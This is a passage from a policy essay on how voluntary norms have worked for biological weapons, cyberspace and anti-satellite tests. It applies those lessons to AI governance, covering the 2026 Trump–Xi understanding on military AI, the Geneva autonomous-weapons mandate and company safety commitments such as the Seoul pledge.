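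No breach of the moratorium came to light. Outsiders could not see what laboratories were doing, but scientists have to publish their methods to get credit for a discovery, so it would have been hard to get credit for a forbidden experiment. Some scientists did break the guidelines. In 1977 it emerged that a team at the University of California, San Francisco had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team had already destroyed the results. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles tried an unapproved gene therapy on two patients abroad, and the NIH cut some of his funding.

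Congress considered bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. Companies that took no federal money complied only voluntarily. The NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, as the feared hazards did not appear. Soft law worked here much as its defenders hope it will for AI, because the NIH, as a funder, kept records, punished breaches and changed the rules when the evidence changed.

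### Eleven norms for cyberspace

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly called on all its members, without a vote, to be guided by them. In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, Kastelic (2026) found no record of any state explicitly opposing them. But no country had gone first by giving something up, and states could support the norms without giving up anything themselves.

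Only three of the eleven norms in Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* are prohibitions. The others ask states to cooperate, protect their own systems or share information. The most important prohibition covers damage to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, but it applies only when a state's activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law". A state can therefore claim that an attack was lawful and did not violate the norm. The wording also does not clearly cover a state that breaks into a power company's network and waits there without damaging anything.

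In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks in 2020. Russia denied involvement.

Attribution is slow, and RUSI's *New Ways to Frame Responsible Cyber Behaviour Beyond the UN* reports that most states also avoid naming violators in public. They condemn the behaviour in general terms and respond with discreet diplomatic and technical measures. This may prevent a dispute from escalating, but it leaves the violating government with no public accusation to answer.

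At the UN, states have mostly argued about whether they need new rules. A working group that met from 2021 to 2025 heard more than 800 statements on the subject. Russia, Cuba and a few others said that voluntary norms were ineffective and called for a binding treaty. Canada, Germany, the United States and others replied that the real problem was that states weren't complying with the existing norms. States proposed several new norms, some of them on AI, but Kastelic reports that none won consensus. A permanent UN body took over the discussion in 2026.

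The norms have given governments shared terms, detailed guidance and a voluntary checklist. Several governments have described how they built the norms into national policy. Russia submitted a review of how its legislation complies with them. A review of legislation does not show what a state's hackers do abroad, which is the conduct the norms were meant to restrain.

### The pledge not to blow up satellites

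In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from Earth straight to their target. Canada joined in May, and five more countries had followed by the end of October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022).

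The pledge restricts destructive tests, not the technology used in them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains that missile-defence interceptors need the same motors, sensors and guidance as anti-satellite missiles. A ban on the technology would therefore have covered defences that the United States wanted to keep. A destructive test is also impossible to hide, and nobody disputes who carried it out. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that China's 2007 test produced over 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, more than 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years later.

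On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on states to commit not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. Far fewer states made the commitment themselves. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, counted 37 by October 2023, after the European Union's members had joined. The Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023) gives 38 as of November 2024, about a quarter of the number that had voted in favour. Sooi found that one reason is that many developing countries lack the technical and legal expertise to judge what the commitment would mean for them.

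Which states have not made the pledge matters more than how many have. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite in this way. Of these four, only the United States is among the 38 states that made the pledge, so the other 37 gave up something they had never done. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

No destructive test has come to light since the pledge, but such tests were already rare. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) cites 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968, or about 0.3 a year. If tests occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in the four and a half years to October 2026 is:

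P(no test) = e^(−rate × years) = e^(−0.3 × 4.5) ≈ 0.26

At the slower rate since 2000, with four tests in about 22 years, the chance of no tests since 2022 is about 44 percent, so the pause might well have happened without any pledge.

States can also compete in ways the pledge does not cover. It does not stop anyone from developing anti-satellite missiles or using them in a war. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons in orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). The pledge does not mention such weapons. It has not become law, and the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out that any American administration can drop it. The pledge was not among the seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space that the United States presented to a UN group in July 2026.

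### Conditions under which norms hold

Four conditions seem to separate the stronger cases from the weaker ones. The norm has a bright line, meaning that people who know the facts can agree on whether an act breaks it. The conduct is visible, meaning that outsiders can learn those facts. The first actor to adopt the norm gives up little, and only a few actors can commit the forbidden act.

| Norm | Bright line | Visible conduct | Low cost to first mover | Few capable actors | Record |
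|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | For weapons, but not for research | No | Yes | Yes, at first | A treaty in 1972, then a secret Soviet breach |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Mostly, through publication | No, but the cost was brief | Yes | No known breach of the pause |
| Cyberspace | No | Rarely | Nobody moved first | No | Repeated attacks |
| Satellites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, four | No known breach, but three of the four have not joined |

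The most useful comparison is between the norms on biological weapons and on destroying satellites. In both cases the United States moved first, gave up little, and faced few rivals with the same ability. The Soviet Union could hide a biological weapons programme for years, whereas destroying a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track. Whether others can see a violation therefore probably matters more than how many states sign, since almost every government supports the norms on biological weapons and cyberspace.

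However, four cases are too few to establish the four conditions, because other differences could explain the results, such as the NIH's control over research money or the moratorium's short duration. The conditions also do not identify which norm is worth having. Dickey and Gleason (2024) faced a similar problem when they applied criteria to possible successors to the anti-satellite pledge, and they did not choose one.

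### Whether states keep only cheap promises

Sceptics argue more simply that states keep the norms that require little sacrifice. Nixon gave up biological weapons when the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that he also wanted to mislead other countries into thinking these weapons had little military use, although secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. The renunciation would then have served American interests by making poorer states less likely to build a cheap rival to the atomic bomb.

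The history of anti-satellite tests also fits the sceptical view. The United States last destroyed a satellite in 2008, and it can check its missiles through simulations and missile-defence trials. Restraint was much harder to sustain when the tests seemed more valuable. In 1985 Congress barred American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union conducted none, and the next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

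The Lowy Institute article argues that each side still offers binding rules only where it gives up little. Russia and China want a treaty banning weapons in orbit, which would block the interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile-defence system. The United States prefers voluntary rules on behaviour, and its pledge covers a kind of test that Russia and China have carried out.

Defenders of norms reply that a norm can matter even when someone breaks it, because the violator has to hide or justify what it did. The Soviet Union had to run much of its weapons programme behind a civilian front and lie about the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Defectors could then do serious damage by telling the truth. In space, where concealment is impossible, Russia's foreign ministry claimed that the debris from its 2021 test posed no threat. It did so before the American pledge, so some expectation against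 creating debris probably already existed.

The pledge also put Russia and China on the defensive. The United States had often been in that position in UN votes on space security, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, because it opposed a Russian and Chinese draft treaty without offering an alternative. In 2022 Russia and China had to explain their votes against a popular resolution. Sooi found that the states that opposed it gave strikingly similar reasons, including that binding law should come first and that the resolution was too narrow, neither of which defends blowing up satellites.

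This reply has limits, because the Soviet programme still grew to employ tens of thousands of people even though concealment made it more difficult. The reply is even weaker for cyberspace, since states were already hiding their attacks before 2015.

The scientists' moratorium is the best evidence against the sceptics. The letter's signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and could have gained from being first with the experiments they postponed. But they lost only a few months and could expect to resume. The four cases show that a norm can lead capable people to accept a modest, temporary sacrifice, but none shows a norm alone stopping a powerful state from doing something it badly wanted to do.

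### The conditions applied to AI

None of the four AI norms, as usually worded, meets all the conditions. Entries marked "inference" are the author's judgement, and the others are based on published findings.

| AI norm | Bright line | Visible conduct | Low cost to first mover | Few capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment without meaningful evaluation | No. Experts have not agreed on what "state of the art" testing means | Partly. Outsiders can see a public release but not use inside a company (inference) | No. An uninformative test could cost a company a release (inference) | Yes, at the frontier |
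| No biological or cyber capability released without control | No. "Meaningful uplift" gives no number | Yes for published weights, no for weak vetting of users (inference) | Yes for developers that keep their weights private, no for open ones (inference) | Only for months, until open models catch up |
| A person accountable for every lethal decision | No. States have not fully agreed on definitions | No. The difference can be one software setting | No. An army may fear an enemy that fires faster (inference) | No. Many forces can combine cheap drones with software (inference) |
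| No machine passing as a person | Mostly. A claim to be human is easy to recognise (inference) | Partly. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but people often mistake machines for humans | Yes. A notice leaves the product unchanged (inference) | No. People can run open models without any marking |

Following the norm on impersonation requires giving up the least, and the norm is fairly clear about direct claims to be human. This is consistent with how quickly it has moved into law. But as with the cyber norms, a very large number of people could break it, and many would be hard to trace. Companies with a public reputation will probably comply, while fraudsters continue much as before.

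The norm on lethal decisions most resembles the norm on biological weapons after 1972. Armies could support it publicly while breaking it inside systems that outsiders are not allowed to inspect, and an army that complied would struggle to prove that it had. The incentive to cheat may be stronger than it was for biological weapons, because autonomous weapons are useful in ordinary battles.

A more narrowly worded norm can satisfy more of the conditions, as the United States showed when it chose to restrict a test instead of a technology. An equivalent for AI would be a promise not to publish the weights of any model that gives novices more than a stated amount of help with biological weapons. Publication is visible, the developer can be identified, and any competent laboratory can use the public weights to test whether the model exceeds the limit. Few developers could break the promise at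 first, because few can train such a model. States or developers would still have to agree on the limit, and the trial with novices shows that measurements of such help are imprecise.

Like the anti-satellite pledge, this promise would require the first movers to give up little. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep the weights of their strongest models private, so they could sign at once. Z.ai and Moonshot AI, whose business depends partly on open release, would have to give up much more. They could object, as Russia and China did in 2022, that the rule is too narrow and restrains only the rivals of those proposing it. The offer would be harder to dismiss if it also restricted something closed developers value, such as using their strongest models internally before outsiders have tested them, but the first movers would then have to give up more.

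## How governments have taken on AI norms without a treaty

Even a well-worded norm restrains a government only once that government commits to it, which it can do without a treaty. The least formal way is for two leaders to reach an understanding in conversation. More formally, willing states can sign a declaration, sometimes together with companies. The most formal way is for the members of a standing forum to adopt a decision that all of them accept. Governments have tried all three for AI, mainly for its military uses. In one week of November 2026, they sought an understanding between two leaders in Shenzhen and a forum decision in Geneva.

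### The Shenzhen understanding

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He worded the agreement in three ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

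- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These wordings would permit very different things.

| Situation | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launch of a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
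| Software starts a war by ordering a missile strike | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A drone picks out and kills a person during an operation that a general ordered | Probably forbidden | Unclear, because one killing may not be "major" | Allowed |
| A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile by itself | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| An officer approves each target that software suggests after 20 seconds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

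The first wording would rule out defensive systems that navies already rely on, unless switching one on counts as involvement. Neither government is likely to have meant to rule those out, so the narrower wordings are probably closer to what the two men discussed. No version covers the hurried officer, who is involved in the decision but has no meaningful control over it.

Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's, which described something the two countries had already agreed on. Trump told reporters that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He was describing a future step, and he gave no details or timetable.

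Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It doesn't mention military AI or claim that Trump accepted Xi's appeal. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

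China may have agreed to more than it published, since a government has reasons not to write down limits on its armed forces. Or Bessent may have described a general exchange as a specific agreement. The public record doesn't show which happened, and that is a serious weakness in a norm. If an autonomous Chinese weapon killed people next year, Beijing could say it had never accepted a rule against this, and Washington could cite only a television interview in response.

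According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

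### The nuclear statement of 2024

Xi's earlier agreement with President Biden is a better model. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China repeated the point in its summary of the meeting, as the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reported at the time in *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*.

That statement covers one kind of decision, which very few people can make and everyone would recognise. Both governments agreed in writing to "control", a higher standard than involvement. The agreement required little of them, however. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so the main gain was that China joined them.

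Even this clearer commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon and does not mention the software that might inform it. A president with ten minutes to respond to a computer's warning of an attack would control the decision but might be unable to check the warning. The statement also does not provide for inspections, which neither country would likely accept inside its nuclear command system.

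### A channel for warnings

The two countries also talk about AI regularly. Their first formal talks, in Switzerland in May 2024, apparently did not cover nuclear decisions. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that after a summit in September 2026, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said Trump and Xi had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, have met to set up a dialogue in which each side can notify the other of AI threats.

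A warning channel could be valuable in the hours after a malfunction. If an American drone attacked a Chinese ship because of a software fault, a quick admission might prevent retaliation. But China would have to believe the admission, and a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to blame a fault. The channel works better if each side already knows how the other supervises its weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding did nothing to provide that knowledge.

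Trade disputes could also disrupt the talks. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. He may be right, because both countries benefit from preventing an accidental war even while they compete over chips. But the commitment rests mainly on what the two leaders remember agreeing to, so it depends heavily on how well they get along.

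### Declarations by willing states

A declaration has a public text and a list of signatories, and nobody can veto it, because states that dislike it can stay out. The main examples for military AI come from a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The United States launched its own political declaration the same year.

| Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
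|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Declaration, A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The 35 states that signed in Spain accepted 20 principles. They affirmed that humans remain responsible for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and operator training. They also agreed to share information about their national oversight, but only when consistent with national security. An army could meet most of these principles by describing its existing practices.

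The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, explained governments' hesitation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would prefer that everybody accept limits, but each does better without limits of its own, whatever its rivals do. This explains well why states resist a ban on autonomous weapons, but it is a poor explanation for their refusal to sign the principles, because testing weapons and training operators makes an army more effective. Several attendees gave a simpler explanation, that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of joint texts.

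China's record also suggests that content was not always the obstacle. China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi agreed to much the same thing with Biden. Beijing may have disliked other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make the commitment as one of two great powers rather than one of 60 signatories.

Wording can also weaken without a veto. The first version of the American declaration, from February 2023, asked states to keep human control over nuclear decisions. The revised version, which other states began to endorse in November 2023, dropped that request but kept a list of sensible practices, such as legal reviews, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

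The loss of the United States matters more than the fall from about 60 endorsements to 35. When the United States was a signatory, other governments could ask the country that had written much of the existing practice to explain its conduct. The A Coruña declaration still gives its 35 signatories a shared standard, but like the satellite pledge, it mostly applies to states whose weapons are not the ones that worry people most.

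### Joint texts with companies

States cannot carry out most AI norms alone, because companies build and run the systems. Governments and companies therefore sometimes sign the same document, as they did with a joint call in Paris on 9 November 2026. It is too soon to tell whether the signatories will keep to it, but there is a record of how well signatories have kept to an older text of this kind.

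In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and large internet companies promised to stop the spread of terrorist and violent extremist material online. The United States declined to join, citing free expression, but joined in 2021 under a new president.

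Another mass shooting, in Buffalo, New York, tested the promise in May 2022. The gunman broadcast it on Twitch, a streaming service owned by Amazon, one of the original signatories. Twitch cut off the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, whereas in 2019 the whole 17-minute video had gone out before Facebook acted. But viewers had already copied the Buffalo video, and one copy on a smaller site drew more than three million views.

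Twitch might have acted just as quickly without the Christchurch Call, since no company wants to host such a video. The case still shows both the value and the limits of a joint text, because large companies with reputations to protect built better systems, but the video spread through a service that had less at stake. A joint text on AI would have the same problem with people who run open-weight models, who may never have heard of it.

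### How "negotiate" became "elaborate" in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 member states. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, each of which binds the states that accept it. The members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Consensus has occasionally produced strong rules. In 1995 the members banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in war.

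Their review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. A group of government experts had spent three years preparing for it. The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report contained elements of a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement would be legally binding.

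The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, then proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, also wanted to open negotiations. Britain, Germany and France suggested a compromise in which states would negotiate an instrument and decide its legal force later, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

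*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the president's proposal shrank. Magnus Løvold followed the drafting for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| When | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", and either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
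| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

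Delegates spent much of the week looking for words that nobody could object to, and the wording sometimes lost meaning as a result. Løvold reports that hardly anyone seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. Any promise of a treaty had already been dropped from the 2:00 draft, but Russia reportedly still rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

### What the Geneva decision requires

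The change of verb drew the most attention, but it may be a smaller loss than the requirement that the text prohibit or restrict something, which the Geneva decision dropped. A mandate to "elaborate" can still produce a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the resulting convention in 2024. That committee knew it was writing a treaty, but the Geneva decision doesn't specify whether its instrument will be one. Experts could satisfy the decision with a set of recommendations.

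The new mandate is still a small advance on the earlier ones, which the United Nations published in the convention's documents (2022, 2025).

| Mandate from | What the experts had to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts' mandate returned to the verb used in 2021, while the expected product grew from measures to elements and then to a whole instrument. At this rate the members could agree on a text in 2028, but the experts must also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A single state could block the text, the recommendation or the final adoption.

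Thöni argued that the outcome proved diplomacy could still "deliver concrete results" in a divided world, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and stressed that a binding agreement remained possible. But Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty, called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International accused states of putting off the problem for two more years, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

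Both sides describe the text accurately. It was worth accepting if supporters of a treaty use the two years to agree among themselves on detailed prohibitions, which they can adopt elsewhere when the forum fails. If they spend the time arguing with Russia instead, the delay helps armies that are already deploying more autonomy every month.

### The American and Russian reasons

The United States argues that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons and that guidelines would be enough. It has a reasonable point, because that law covers every kind of weapon. The Red Cross replies that the law does not deal adequately with the risks of autonomous weapons, above all their unpredictability. For instance, existing law forbids attacking civilians but does not specify how reliably a weapon must recognise them before a commander may use it.

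Guidelines could supply such figures, and the states that own the weapons might help write them. But the United States asked for five years to write a non-binding text, while treaty supporters asked for two years, and some for only one, to write a binding text. The American plan therefore lacks speed, the usual advantage of soft law.

Russia, too, has argued that existing law is sufficient, but it announced no public position before the conference and fought mostly over procedure. It refused to approve the agenda unless observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, spoke only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The dispute forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) records a similar Russian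 objection at the convention's 2024 meeting.

A Russian delegate accused the European Union of making "politically motivated statements". Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. On the last night, Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, which would mean that the other delegations could not change Russia's position by arguing or redrafting the text.

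Løvold describes both the United States and Russia as gradually weakening the draft during the week, but he and other reporters name Russia as the state that objected at the end. The United States got an outcome close to its preference without having to cast the last veto in public.

### How many states want binding rules

Press reports and campaigners give very different numbers for the support behind a treaty, largely because they count different things. At least 50 countries called for a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules, including France and Germany, although both had also backed the compromise that left open whether the rules would be legally binding. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured moving to negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, or 55 percent of its membership.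 Reuters reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that support a binding instrument in general.

The most widely backed of these steps was a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, which 163 states voted for in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists five votes against it, from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine states abstained, including China.

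The resolution won 97 percent of the votes cast for or against it, but a month later its supporters could not get the word "negotiate" into a decision in Geneva. The committee decides by majority and its resolutions don't oblige anyone to negotiate, so a government can vote yes while committing itself to almost nothing. In Geneva the same governments were deciding what they would have to do, and any one of them could block the decision. The vote is good evidence of what most governments want others to think they favour, but weaker evidence of what they would sign.

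China's abstention is harder to interpret. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A month after China declined to support negotiations on autonomous weapons, Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The United States voted no and then announced an agreement on human involvement. Both governments evidently find it easier to endorse the principle of human control than a process that would define it.

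### Ways around the veto

Some observers and former military officers say states should be prepared to consider a new process outside the current UN framework, like the one that produced the landmine ban. The General Assembly could also take over. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Within days its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

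Negotiating outside the forum avoids the veto, but it does not make the major powers join. In 2017 a majority of states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. Countries can also leave a treaty when danger rises. During 2025 five European countries that border Russia began to withdraw from the landmine convention because they thought they might need mines to stop an invasion.

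A treaty without the United States, Russia and China could still be useful. It would reduce the market for autonomous weapons by binding many countries that buy them, and it would define terms that the large powers have kept vague. The landmine treaty influenced American policy even though the United States never joined it. But supporters should expect less influence over outsiders this time, because autonomous drones are quickly becoming more valuable to modern armies, whereas landmines were an old weapon of declining value.

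### Washington's opposition to global rules

The American position in Geneva is part of a wider policy. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign a general statement on AI that about 60 countries, including China, endorsed at a summit in Paris. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. On the day he met Xi, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

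The main argument for this policy is that international rules could slow American companies while China ignored them. This argument has some force for rules that nobody can verify, since the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that one side can keep a promise while the other only appears to. It is weaker for rules that China would also want. Trump seems to accept some of these, since he promised joint guardrails with Xi on the same trip.

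Washington therefore objects more to who makes the rules than to having rules. It has accepted bilateral talks with its main rival and a voluntary accord with its own companies, but it resists texts in which 160 other governments have a say. This approach suits dangers that only the two countries can cause, such as a war between them started by a software error. It does much less about cheap autonomous drones, because many armies and armed groups can build them and countries have little reason to follow rules they had no part in writing.

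### The deadline at the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was more ambitious, urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcement. Its organisers launched it at the UN in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers. Its examples of red lines included handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, autonomous killing, impersonation of humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves without control.

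António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set the same year as his deadline for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. He leaves office at the end of December without one. The broader agreement proposed in the Global Call did not exist in early December either, and no forum was close to adopting it.

Governments have acted on some of the individual norms. The United States and China have a written commitment on nuclear decisions, and they may have a spoken one on other military operations. The experts in Geneva have until 2028 to produce a text on autonomous weapons. Several legal systems restrict impersonation, although there is no international agreement on it. Governments have made no comparable commitments to one another on biological and cyber capabilities, or on systems that nobody can evaluate.

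The campaign's supporters can reasonably say that its deadline gave officials and journalists a date to work towards, even though governments missed it. But the campaign was probably wrong to demand a single agreement, because the red lines differ so much in who could cross them and who would have to give something up. A government willing to rule out nuclear launch by computer may refuse to discuss its drones, and under a single agreement its objection on drones could hold up the rule on nuclear launch.

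The United States will host the Group of 20 large economies in Miami in mid-December. It has made less regulation a theme of its G20 presidency, so a joint text that restricts AI is unlikely. The summit is more useful as a chance for American and Chinese officials to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing. They could start by publishing the same sentence in English and Chinese and defining a "major military operation".

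## How companies bind themselves, and when they stop

Companies build and run most of the systems that AI norms concern, so their commitments can take effect without agreement between governments. A company can publish a safety framework, join a pledge with other companies, or limit what its customers may do.

A safety framework describes what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. The company writes it and can rewrite it at any time, as OpenAI was doing in August 2026. For years, a company that changed or ignored its framework risked only embarrassment. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to justify any material change within 30 days, though they can still weaken a framework if they explain why.

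No company can rewrite a joint pledge alone, and leaving one openly would attract attention. But a signatory can stay and do very little to fulfill it. The other signatories are its competitors, and they have little reason to complain if their own records are no better.

The limits a supplier places on its customers are terms of sale. The supplier can change its standard terms whenever it likes but needs the customer's agreement to change a signed contract. Keeping such a limit may hurt the supplier more than dropping it, because the customer can buy elsewhere or, if it is a government, retaliate.

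### The promise made at Seoul

The most widely signed joint pledge is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), written with South Korea. Sixteen companies accepted it in May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025. Its central promise has four steps:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before deployment.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".
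3. Explain how safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds.
4. Continue to develop or deploy the model only if the remaining risks stay below them.

If no safeguard can achieve this, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That commitment allows a company to build a model with very dangerous abilities as long as the company judges its safeguards sufficient. Each company also chooses the thresholds after signing and measures the risks itself, with outside advice "as appropriate". The commitment is therefore weaker than the red line it sounds like, and weaker than a summary on Longterm Wiki, which describes it as a promise not to develop or deploy models that exceed the thresholds.

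The signatories were to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. At the end of that year, METR counted published policies from twelve of the twenty signatories. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had signed at Seoul but was not among the twelve. It has since published the weights of GLM-5.3, which it cannot withdraw if it later decides the risks are intolerable.

Signatories have also disagreed with outsiders about how open they must be. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The signatories had promised public transparency but set no deadline, so neither side could prove its case. Similarly, before Seoul, four developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to allow testing before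 release, but Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that three of them had not yet given the UK's testing institute access by April 2024.

No case has clearly tested the promise to stop. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber, then released it with safeguards it considered adequate. The Seoul text allows this. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but Altman described that as normal business. The promise may appear unbroken mainly because outsiders would struggle to show a breach. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the pledge, told Tech Monitor that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

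### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic once promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The company said it would instead publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

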